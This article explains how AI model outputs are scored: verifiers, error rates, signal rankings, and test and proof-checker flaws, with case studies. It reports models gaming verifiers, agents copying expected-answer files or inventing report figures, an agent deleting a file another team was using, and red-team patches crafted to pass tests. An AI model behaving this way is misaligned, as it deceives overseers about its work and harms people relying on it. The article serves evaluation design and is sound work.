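# Scoring AI model outputs: how the available signals rank, how each one fails, and how to combine them

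## What it means to score a model's output, and how a score goes wrong

A language model turns a prompt into an output, such as the answer to a sum, a program, an essay or a series of actions on a computer. Scoring that output means giving it a verdict, a grade or a rank. The scorer can be a program, a second model or a person, and the verdict, grade or rank it produces is called the signal. Practitioners usually rank the five common kinds of signal in this order, from strongest to weakest: a programmatic check, a match with a stored reference answer, a model's grade against written criteria, a preference between two outputs, and easily measured stand-ins for quality such as length. A scorer that returns only "correct" or "incorrect" is called a verifier.

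People could in principle do all of this by reading the outputs, but there are too many to read. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimals, which required 256 verdicts at each of up to 500 steps, or up to 128,000 for a single run.

### What scores are for

The most familiar use of scoring is to measure a model without changing it. A developer runs the model on a fixed set of tasks, scores every output and compares the share that passed with that of another model or an earlier version of the same one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the scorer a "grader", and a single task can have several. A coding task, for example, might use tests to check whether the program works and a model to grade how readable it is.

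A model often gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, and a system can use scores to choose among them. In best-of-n selection, the system samples n outputs and keeps the one the scorer rates highest. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) splits this method's chance of success into two factors, the probability that at least one candidate is correct and the probability that the scorer picks a correct candidate if there is one. Drawing more samples reliably raises the first probability but raises the second much less. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, repeated sampling from the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only about 43%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) distinguishes ranking, which selects the best of several candidates,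 from verification, which accepts or rejects each candidate separately. If a verifier accepts more than one, the system still needs a rule for choosing among them, such as taking one at random.

The remaining use is training, which treats the score as a reward and adjusts the model to increase it. For years that reward usually came from a reward model, which people train on pairwise preferences to give any output a numerical score. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes such models as proxy objectives.

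Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, replaces the reward model with an automatic check, called a verifier. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name along with a family of openly released models, which earned a reward only when the check found an output correct. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes the training loop in four steps. The current model, called the policy, produces a group of outputs for one prompt. The verifier scores each output. The training program normalizes each score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation. It then adjusts the model to make above-average outputs more likely and below-average ones less likely. If two outputs in a group of eight pass, those two each get a normalized score of about +1.7 and the other six each get about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight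 fail, every normalized score is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The loop depends only on whether an output passed the check, which doesn't guarantee that the output was correct.

### The quality wanted and the signal that stands in for it

A flight-booking agent can finish by telling the customer that the flight is booked. Anthropic's guide uses this example to distinguish the agent's closing message from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database. A scorer that reads the message will usually agree with one that queries the database, but they disagree when the agent is mistaken, which is the case the score is meant to catch. The database query is a much better signal of whether the customer got what they wanted, but it can still mislead, since the reservation could be for the wrong date.

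The designer of a scoring system decides which quality it should measure, and that decision determines what counts as an error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, gives the example of a mathematics answer that is correct but rests on faulty reasoning. A verifier that accepts this answer makes an error if the designer wants valid reasoning, but not if the designer wants only a correct final answer.

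Counting errors requires an oracle, meaning a scorer that everyone agrees to treat as always right. Arithmetic has a real one, which is why Egashira and colleagues worked with sums. They could plot the reward the model was earning from a faulty verifier beside the reward a perfect verifier would have given it. Most tasks have no real oracle, so careful human labels have to serve as one.

A score can differ greatly from the quality it is meant to measure, and it can be too low as well as too high. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that asks an agent to reproduce published research results. A researcher then found that the grading rejected "96.12" where the stored answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random elements nobody could reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after these problems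 were fixed, partly because Anthropic also gave the model a less restrictive scaffold, the software through which it acts.

### Counting the errors

A verifier can err by accepting a bad output, which is a false positive, or by rejecting a good one, which is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of bad outputs that it accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of good outputs that it rejects. Much of the confusion about scorers comes from forgetting that these rates have different denominators.

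Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 200 of them correct, and a verifier with a 10% false positive rate and a 5% false negative rate scores them all.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| All outputs | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

The verifier accepts 270 of the 1,000 outputs, so the reported pass rate is 27%, when the true figure is 20%. Precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, is 190 out of 270, or 70%. Recall, the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, is 190 out of 200, or 95%, and always equals 1 minus the false negative rate. Wrong outputs outnumber correct ones four to one here, so a false positive rate of only 10% is enough to make nearly a third of the accepted outputs wrong.

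One further number combines the two error rates. The Youden index, or J, comes from medical testing:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

In the example, J is 1 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.85. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. When J is 0, the verifier accepts good and bad outputs at the same rate, so its verdict carries no information. When J is below 0, it accepts bad outputs at a higher rate than good ones.

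J is useful because precision moves with the model under test. Give the same verifier a weak model with only 20 correct outputs in 1,000. It accepts 19 good outputs and 98 bad ones, so precision drops to 16% and the reported pass rate is 11.7% against a true 2%. Give it a strong model with 800 correct outputs and it accepts 760 good and 20 bad. Precision is now 97%, and the reported 78% is slightly too low. The error rates, and therefore J, are the same throughout. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, write the relation out for a model whose true share of correct outputs is x:

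reported pass rate = recall · x + false positive rate · (1 − x)

With the example's numbers, this comes to 0.10 + 0.85x. A model that is never right would score 0.10. The 0.85 is J, which shrinks differences between models, so a true gap of ten points appears as 8.5 points.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor substitute for J. A verifier that rejected all 1,000 outputs would be right 800 times, giving it an accuracy of 80% but a J of 0. Collot and colleagues report a less extreme, real case in which two model judges looked for rare safety violations. One had an accuracy of 90% and a J of 0.49, and the other had an accuracy of 85% and a J of 0.61. Anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked the judge that was worse at telling violations from harmless outputs.

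J has a limitation too, because it treats the two kinds of error as interchangeable. If all of the example's error came from accepting bad outputs, the verifier would accept 15% of the bad outputs and all of the good ones. That would be 200 good and 120 bad outputs, a precision of 62.5%. If all of the error came from rejecting good outputs, the verifier would accept 170 good outputs and no bad ones, a precision of 100%. J is 0.85 in both cases, so both error rates are worth reporting alongside it.

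A verifier's error rates also depend on which model it is judging. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had one model judge two others' answers to the same biology questions, and estimated the judge's J at 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes reporting the raw share of answers judged correct as common practice. For any imperfect judge, that share is wrong unless the two kinds of error happen to cancel, which they do at the example's rates when two-thirds of the answers are correct. Known error rates can be used to correct the share, but only if they hold for the model being judged.

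### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Two verifiers with identical error rates can still fail in quite different ways, depending on which outputs they get wrong.

A random error in a score doesn't depend on what the output contains. If a clerk copying exam marks into a spreadsheet accidentally mistypes one in fifty, which pupils are affected is a matter of luck, and no pupil can influence it. Egashira and colleagues define a random error more exactly as one that, given whether the output is correct, is independent of both the question and the output. The error rates therefore stay constant however the model changes.

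A systematic error depends on some property of the question or the output. A marker whose answer key gives 1/2 and who marks 0.5 wrong will make the same mistake every time, and marking the papers again does not help. Pupils can adapt by learning to write fractions, and models adapt in a similar way. Egashira and colleagues built a verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English. The false negative rate began close to 100% but fell quickly, because one model had switched to Chinese and the other had begun to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

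An exploitable error is a systematic false positive that a model can learn to trigger on purpose. A vending machine that accepts metal washers as coins may lose a few cans a year until people nearby find out, and then it fills up with washers. Its false positive rate, measured beforehand on ordinary customers, would have looked excellent. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the verifier accepted any output that contained the word "python". The models began to write imitation program code with an arbitrary number as its supposed result, and their arithmetic collapsed, which would not have happened if they had simply added the word to their usual working. Raising the score without doing the intended task better is called reward hacking.

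Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable only if the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a model on programming tasks whose tests passed some wrong programs. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, this inflated the training reward but left accuracy on new problems unchanged, and the model did not shift towards writing the wrong programs that passed.

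The effect of a verifier's error rate depends on how its verdicts are used. In measurement, the example's 10% false positive rate may be harmless, because two models keep their order as long as the verifier errs equally on both, even though the reported pass rates are off. In best-of-n selection, the harm is harder to avoid. Iyengar shows that when the system submits a random accepted output, its success rate levels off at the verifier's precision. On tasks like those in the example, about three in ten submissions therefore stay wrong however many samples the system draws. In training, random errors at a 10% rate would mostly slow learning, while an exploitable error can start far below 10% and still end in collapse. The training log would not expose that error, because Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that prompts, outputs and verdicts alone look the same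 whether or not the accepted outputs are correct.

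## Choosing the strongest signal a task allows

A designer has to choose a scorer before there are any error rates to compare, and most tasks allow more than one. The usual advice is to use the first of these five signals that the task allows: a programmatic check, a match with a reference answer, a rubric grade, a pairwise preference, or a heuristic such as length. Before matching, the scorer puts the model's answer and the reference answer in canonical form, an agreed way of writing answers. A rubric grade comes from a rubric judge, a language model that applies a list of written criteria called a rubric.

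*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses different signals for different tasks. For programming problems, its scorer runs the program against test cases. For mathematics, the Math-Verify library checks whether two expressions are equivalent. One set of factual questions requires an exact match with the reference answer. For five other question sets, including trivia and medicine, a small language model compares the answer with the reference, and two judges from other model families repeat part of the grading in case the first model makes systematic errors.

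### What makes a signal strong

The most important property of a signal is how strongly a pass implies the quality the designer wants. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) ranks verification schemes by this property alone, based on where the standard of correctness comes from and what a pass guarantees. At level 0, the standard is a language model's own declaration, and a pass guarantees nothing. Level 1 applies fixed rules taken from the task's text, such as a required format. Level 2 compares the output with something independent of the model, such as a known answer or the result of running code, and a pass means that the output is correct but may not be complete. For example, substituting x = 2 into x² = 4 confirms that 2 is a solution but doesn't reveal that −2 is another. At levels 3 and 4, formal systems such as symbolic solvers can also guarantee that nothing is missing. Level 5 would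 extend that guarantee to every property, which Yin argues is impossible.

In this scheme, raising the level requires a better source for the standard, not a better judge. A program that compares outputs with answers written by another language model stays at level 0, however exact the comparison, because the two models may make the same mistakes. Yin's scheme is a conceptual proposal with only modest experiments behind it, but it explains why being programmatic does little by itself to make a signal reliable.

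A strong signal is also repeatable. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied scorers for office work at the data company Scale AI. A rubric judge scored three identical copies of one output 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, while a program gave all three the same score.

The signal should also be hard to game. Flattering language in a memo doesn't affect a program's verdict, but if the program only searches for certain numbers, an agent can pass by writing every number it has into the file. Finally, a person should be able to find out why an output passed. Anyone who reads code can trace the verdict of a short check, but a rubric judge's explanation is itself a model output that someone has to verify.

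The order of the signals depends on which of these four properties is used to rank them. A word count is perfectly repeatable and takes seconds to audit, but heuristics like this come last because a pass implies little and text is easy to pad. The usual order mostly follows the first property, though researchers dispute whether rubric grades rank above pairwise preferences even on that property.

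A designer also has to weigh a signal's strength against its cost and the range of tasks it covers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off. Human grading is expensive and hard to scale, and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, cannot process every mathematical argument. Rubric judges and reward models work on almost any task, but their scores are noisy and they accept many wrong answers. Programs are cheap to run, but Shi and colleagues point out that using them limits a designer to tasks with checkable outcomes. Judges slow training because every step has to wait for a large model to finish grading.

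### One task, five signals

Suppose an agent has to write a short memo for a company's sales director on the quarter's sales, using a spreadsheet of orders. It submits the memo and the script that calculated the figures. The correct total is $4,412,000 across four regions.

The programmatic check reruns the script on the spreadsheet and tests whether the results match the figures in the memo. It can then change one order in a copy of the spreadsheet and run the script again to catch a script that prints a fixed number. If both runs give the expected results, the memo's figures follow from the data, but the script may still have added up the wrong column, such as orders placed instead of orders paid.

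The finance department already knows the total, so a second scorer can extract the memo's figure, convert "$4.412 million" or "4,412,000 dollars" to 4412000, and compare it with the reference. This catches a figure taken from the wrong column. Unless the designer has allowed for rounding, it also rejects "$4.41 million", which any director would accept. A match also doesn't show where the figure came from. On a task that called for two financial risk reports, Shi and colleagues caught an agent opening the file of expected answers and copying them word for word.

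A rubric judge can grade the memo on listed points: whether it compares the quarter with the previous one, names the region that changed most, gives an explanation that the data support, and warns about missing orders. These points cover much more of what the director needs than the total does. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways such a grade can mislead. The first is that the judge may credit a point that more reliable judges reject, as when the memo names the wrong region and the judge has no spreadsheet to check it against. A better judge fixes this problem but not the second, which is that the rubric may leave something out, so that a memo earns every point without mentioning that the largest customer has left.

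To give a pairwise preference, an analyst reads two memos and picks the one she would send. Her choice can reflect qualities that aren't in the rubric, such as whether the main message comes first. But she will pick one even if both are poor, and unless she redoes the sums, she may well prefer the better-written memo with the wrong total.

The heuristic requires 150 to 300 words and a mention of every region. It takes almost no compute and catches an empty file or a memo that leaves out the West, but it also passes a page of filler that names all four regions.

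Each part of the task has its own strongest signal, and no single signal covers the whole memo. The designer should therefore list the things the director needs and go down the five kinds of signal separately for each.

| What the director needs | Strongest signal available |
|---|---|
| Figures that follow from the spreadsheet | Rerun the script on the original and on an altered copy |
| The right total | Match with the finance department's figure, after agreed rounding |
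| Every region covered | Program that looks for each region together with its own figure |
| An explanation that the data support | Rubric judge with access to the spreadsheet |
| A memo that reads well | Analyst's choice between pairs, on a sample |
| No more than 300 words | Word count |

The last row is a programmatic check, although it counts words as the heuristic did. If the director asked for at most 300 words, the word count measures the requirement itself. A word count is a heuristic only when it stands in for something else, such as thoroughness.

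Shi and colleagues use much the same procedure on real office tasks. They start from rubrics written by people, turn every item that a program can evaluate accurately into code, and leave the rest to a judge whose inputs a human expert has verified. The programs agreed with the judge on 99.5% of the items that the judge had passed, but this figure doesn't cover items it had failed. Checking the inputs matters because missing content can distort the score. On a financial memo, the judge gave a known perfect answer only 0.5 because the text-extraction software had dropped the charts, although the judge still marked the chart items correct. Adding a vision model to read the charts raised the score to 0.98.

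Some items must also count more than others. If the twenty items were weighted equally, a wrong total would take only 5% off the memo's score, so Shi and colleagues recommend failing the whole deliverable for an error in a core fact.

### The case for the usual order

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known case of choosing rules over a reward model. DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with two equally weighted rewards. One was for a correct result, which a program checked by comparing final answers or running code against test cases. The other was for placing the reasoning inside designated markers. The company rejected neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that they are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. The model's score on AIME 2024,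 a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is good evidence that simple rules can supply the reward for a long training run, but it doesn't show that a reward model would have done worse.

The company did use reward models for its next model, DeepSeek-R1, which also had to be helpful in ordinary conversation, where no rule could score the responses. It used them only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because it found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking.

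*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) puts the case more strongly, describing exact match with the known answer as giving "unhackable rewards", a view it attributes to earlier work including DeepSeek's. For programs, however, the paper's own reward was the share of test cases passed, which is only as hard to hack as the tests are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reasoning for this view, which is that if a fixed procedure computes the reward, there is no flawed reward model to exploit. The book allows one exception, when an output passes the check without being correct. But that exception includes every false positive, and the argument omits false negatives.

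Measured error rates are better evidence for this order. Gupta and Joshi report figures from Cai and colleagues for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) describes coding tasks whose tests accepted patches known to be wrong. A language model wrote extra tests to block those patches. In one run, a model acting as judge classified 7 of 8 tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

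### Where the order fails

In October 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in a benchmark that scores programs by running tests. A month later, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) still wrote in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* that "In mathematics and code the verifier is exact."

Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey found that whether a scorer wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects work depends on what it checks and who built it, not on its family. Answer-matching rules do mostly err by rejecting good work, and language model judges by accepting bad work, but the exceptions are large enough that a scorer's family alone doesn't reliably predict which error it will make.

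One exception is a rule that tests a proxy, a property that usually accompanies the wanted one. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains labeled eastbound or westbound and asked for the rule behind the labels. A good answer might be that a train is eastbound if it carries a red car. The checker tested whether the answer produced the right labels for those same trains, so an answer that listed the eastbound trains by name also passed. GPT-5-mini never used this shortcut at low reasoning effort, but used it 32 times at medium effort and 84 times at high effort. Gupta and Joshi report that one model's shortcut rate reached 74% on hard tasks.

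Helff and colleagues fixed this with another program, which renamed the trains and applied each answer again. Renaming left real rules intact but made the lists fail. They also trained two copies of one model, changing only the checker. With the original checker, a gap opened between the reward and the share of real rules, while the renaming checker kept that gap near zero. The experiments cover only this one kind of puzzle, but they isolate the cause well because both checkers were deterministic programs of the same family and differed only in what they tested.

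Rajan's extra tests are an exception of the opposite kind. Of these model-written tests, 61.9% were defective, mostly because they rejected the reference patch, the known correct fix, whereas programmatic checks of code are better known for accepting wrong programs. The sample had only 11 tasks. Gupta and Joshi's third case is a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers were artificial corruptions, which may have been easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.

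Model-written checks can also be too lenient. Shi and colleagues had coding models write 603 programmatic checks, all of which gave the reference answer full marks. They then corrupted the most important number in each of 38 deliverables, and none of the corrupted versions failed its check. Twenty-five still received a perfect score. For the other 13, the check detected the error, but averaging it with other items lowered the total by only 0.4% to 10.7%.

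Screening probably explains the difference. Requiring a check to accept a known good answer before use removes its most obvious false negatives, so the errors that remain tend to be false positives. Rajan's results fit this explanation. In three runs that screened the tests before use, every error that execution could settle was a test that passed both the reference patch and the wrong one. When DeepSeek had a model generate tests for competition problems, it used correct programs to remove invalid tests, then selected the tests that exposed flaws in incorrect programs. Information about who built a check should therefore include which answers the builder tested it on.

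On some tasks the order is reversed. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison by Yu and colleagues of three scorers against human labels on questions from general subjects. Each scorer was measured by the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would get 0.5. A rule-based verifier reached 0.61 and a model-based verifier 0.69. The best scorer, at about 0.90, was an easily computed proxy for correctness, the average probability that the model under training assigned to the words of the reference answer. For a scorer that only accepts or rejects, the ranking probability equals (1 + J)/2, so 0.61 would mean a J of 0.22. The rule-based verifier presumably scored low because correct answers to such questions can be worded in more ways than a rule can anticipate.

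Differences within a family can be just as large. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used a range of rubric judges and reward models to pick the best of several answers, and the success rates of individual scorers differed by up to 37.5 percentage points.

The usual order is therefore only a default. It makes sense to look for a programmatic check first, because its results are repeatable and a person can inspect its faults. Gupta and Joshi also consider DeepSeek's reason for choosing rules sound, since false positives do more damage in training than false negatives at the same J. But there is no reason to rank a check first if it tests only a proxy or if nobody has tried it on known bad work. If a rule rejects many valid answers, a judge may be the better choice. Gupta and Joshi think this replaces a mild error with a dangerous one only if the judge's false positives are exploitable, and the ranking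 can change again once training begins.

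## Programmatic checks: tests, proof checkers and state checks

Most problems with programmatic checks come from assuming that a pass proves more than it does. The four common kinds run code against tests, check a formal proof, inspect the state of a computer after an agent has used it, or test whether an output obeys a stated constraint.

### What a pass certifies

A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For a function that recognizes leap years, one test might use 2024, where the correct answer is "yes", and another 2023, where it is "no". Passing both shows only that the function gave the expected results for those inputs on that machine. A function that just checks whether the year is divisible by four would pass both tests, but it would wrongly identify 1900 as a leap year.

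OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, applies unit tests to real software. Each task comes from a problem that the developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects have already fixed. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The scorer then runs both tests that failed on the old code and tests that passed on it. The model doesn't see the tests, and its patch has to pass all of them.

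To use a proof checker such as Lean, someone first has to translate the problem into a formal statement in Lean's language. A model then writes a proof in that language, and the kernel, the small program at Lean's core, checks that every step follows. A proof that passes establishes the formal statement for every case the statement covers, which no finite set of tests can do when the possible inputs are unlimited. The kernel has no access to the original problem, so it can't detect a bad translation.

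After an agent finishes a task in ordinary software, the scorer can query the database or open the files the agent was supposed to change. A pass shows that the inspected items ended up with the right values, but not how the agent got there or what happened to anything the scorer didn't inspect. For example, a check of free disk space would have passed an agent in a test that Faisal (2026) describes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

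Constraint checks test a requirement on the output's form, such as valid JSON, a text format for structured data. A parser either reads the output or reports an error, and a schema can then require certain fields and types. If the designer only needs valid JSON, parsing is about as strong as a signal gets, but it doesn't show that the content is correct. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a machine-learning task whose checker required three numbers in a report and checked that a trained-model file existed. The agent passed by making up plausible numbers and submitting an empty file.

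### Why tests accept wrong programs

Suppose a bug affects a share p of all possible inputs, and a tester draws n inputs at random. The chance that every test misses the bug is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a bug affects 2% of inputs, 20 tests miss it 67% of the time and 150 tests miss it 5% of the time. Getting the chance of a miss down to 5% takes about 3/p tests, where p is the fraction of inputs affected, so a bug that affects one input in a thousand needs about 3,000.

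Adding tests helps only if some of them use inputs where the program fails, so chosen tests can do much better or much worse than random ones. The divide-by-four rule for leap years is wrong for 3 years in every 400, and tests on 20 random years would miss the mistake 86% of the time. A tester who knows the calendar needs to test only the year 1900. But tests for every year from 1901 to 2099 would all pass, because the rule is right throughout that period.

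The formula also holds only if nobody wrote the program with those tests in mind. A program that recognizes the tested inputs can pass and still be wrong on nearly everything else. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan describes a patch that was supposed to rewrite database queries in general but passed using a table of the 16 tested queries.

In 2023 the EvalPlus project measured the effect of thin test suites by multiplying the number of tests in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, by 80. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered models' pass rates by as much as 28.9%, and that 11% of the benchmark's own reference solutions had errors. They also report that extended tests can reject correct programs. On a similar set of exercises, 15.3% of the programs that extended tests rejected had passed the original tests, but inspection showed that only about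 half of these were wrong.

### SWE-bench Verified and its successors

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to filter out faulty tasks from SWE-bench. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. SWE-bench Verified was the standard measure of how well models write software for the next year and a half, so it is the best-studied example of what tests fail to catch.

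Rajan attacked 49 of its tasks using Claude Sonnet 4. For each task, the model saw the problem, the tests and the first 30 lines of the developers' own fix (the gold patch), then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran them and compared the behavior of those that passed with that of the gold patch on further inputs. On 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%), at least one passing patch behaved differently. Gupta and Joshi cite 28.5%, which comes from the 14 tasks counted in the first version of Rajan's paper. On three of those 14, every passing patch turned out to be the correct fix.

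A newer attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, raised the rate to 57.8%, averaged over three runs. When it could not see the gold patch, the rate was 32.0%. The figure therefore depends on the attacker as much as on the tests, and a suite that seemed sound last year may prove poor against this year's models. It also depends on what counts as wrong, since a patch can differ from the gold patch and still be a valid fix. If only differences on inputs mentioned in the problem description are counted, the rates were 8.2% for the older attacker and 21.8% for the newer one.

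These attacks show what the tests permit. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined what models actually submit by strengthening the tests for about half of the 500 tasks and rescoring patches from the 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it to fifth place.

Rajan's count of wrong passes on a different benchmark, DeepSWE, is far lower. Of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, 542 (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a requirement that the task stated. But two reviewing models agreed that only 47 of these were wrong, and a stricter review by a model confirmed 12, or 0.9% of all passing patches, and left 15 undecided. The 0.9% is a lower bound, and no person labeled any of the cases. The two studies don't contradict each other, since they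 cover different benchmarks. Still, the drop from 542 to 12 shows how much an estimate of wrong passes depends on the standard of proof. Failing a new test doesn't prove that a patch is wrong, since most of the model-written repair tests in Rajan's audit were defective.

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, its first reason was that the tests rejected some correct solutions. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious problems in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the task description didn't mention. For example, one test suite imported a new function by name, so a working solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior beyond what was described. One task described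 a single problem, but the developers' fix had addressed three, and the tests checked all three.

The 59.4% figure can't be extended to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a model had struggled with. Even so, the roughly 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

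OpenAI's second reason was that some models did pass such tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's later release history. All the frontier models OpenAI probed could reproduce the gold patch or details of the task text for at least some tasks. Those tasks had evidently been in their training data, so hiding the test files no longer kept their contents secret.

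OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict and some because they check too little. Engineers named tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while an automated review supervised by a researcher found such tests in only 4.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking service Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

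The second version of SWE-Bench Pro, with repaired tasks, took 404 hours of engineers' time, but Rajan still found wrong patches that passed on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) criticizes OpenAI for publishing the results of both audits without the labels for each task. He wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail that includes the unstated requirements in its tests and a second score on any cleaner subset.

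### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A formal proof covers every input, so the weak point is the statement being proved. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five Lean benchmarks in 13 released versions, about 10,000 problems with many duplicates. Its automated checkers produced 4,833 findings. Most were only warnings for human review, but 398 came with mechanical proof of a defect, and more than half of those were in one benchmark, ProverBench.

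Many of the errors come from conventions that differ between Lean and ordinary mathematics. Lean gives every operation a result, so dividing 2 by 0 yields 0, and subtracting 3 from 2 also yields 0 if the numbers are natural numbers. A statement that looks right can therefore mean something else. Other errors are translation mistakes. One problem required proving an inequality and finding the cases where the two sides are equal, but its formal version kept only the inequality. In another, the translated assumptions contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the kernel accepted a trivial proof.

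These defects can raise or lower a score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 defective statements and ran two theorem-proving models on both versions. Neither model could prove any of the originals, which were unprovable, but one proved 3 of the corrected statements and the other proved 2. Twenty problems are too few to estimate the size of the effect well, but the result shows that impossible problems had been lowering the models' scores. Mistranslations that make a problem easier raise scores instead, and pass rates fell when the researchers used a corrected edition of a benchmark that had many such errors.

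The same thing happens outside benchmarks. Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but only in a weaker version than he had intended. The problem had been mistranslated, and nobody noticed until the system found a trivial proof. *ProofVMM* (2026) describes a different gap, in a project where counting accepted proofs would have suggested steady progress. The kernel had accepted 21 supporting theorems, but none of them led to the target theorem, which remained unproved.

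Finally, the software around the kernel can report that a proof passed when the kernel never accepted it. A bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 caused this for at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving model. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using a patched version, listing the axioms each proof relies on, and banning axioms from problem files, since a model can "prove" a statement by citing an axiom that asserts it. Checking that a formal statement matches the original problem is harder to automate. In their test, GPT-5.2 found 91% of mismatches, but about three-quarters of its alarms were false. It can narrow down what a mathematician has to read, but a mathematician still has to check what it flags.

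### Checks that reject good work

Each additional test can catch more wrong outputs, but it can also reject more correct ones. Suppose a grader requires an output to pass 40 comparisons, each of which wrongly rejects 1% of correct outputs. If the errors are independent, the grader rejects about a third of correct outputs.

OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, has tasks of this kind. Shi and colleagues describe one in which the agent reads emails, finds an approval letter among decoys and compiles a checklist from ten files. The grader compares the result with a reference file once and returns 0 or 1. On the public leaderboard, a leading model gets 0 on this task and two weaker models get 1. In another task, an agent that schedules the right meeting with a small timing error gets 0, the same as an agent that does nothing. A score of 0 can therefore mean anything from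 no work to one trivial error. In training, a near miss would also get the same reward as no attempt.

Giving each item its own score solves this but can award too much credit. Shi and colleagues found checks so weak that an agent could score over 80% by submitting a blank template or the unedited original file. A designer who gives partial credit should therefore also score the untouched starting files and subtract that score from the agent's, because it doesn't reflect the agent's work.

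Strict grading is right for some requirements. If the task gives an exact meeting time, a different time is an error, and a grader that accepts it produces a false positive. A grader is too strict when it enforces requirements the task never stated, as the SWE-bench tests did with function names.

### When the agent can reach the grader

A check that examines the right things can still fail if the agent can read the answers, change the grading code or write the result itself. Better tests don't fix this, so it is worth treating separately from the faults described so far.

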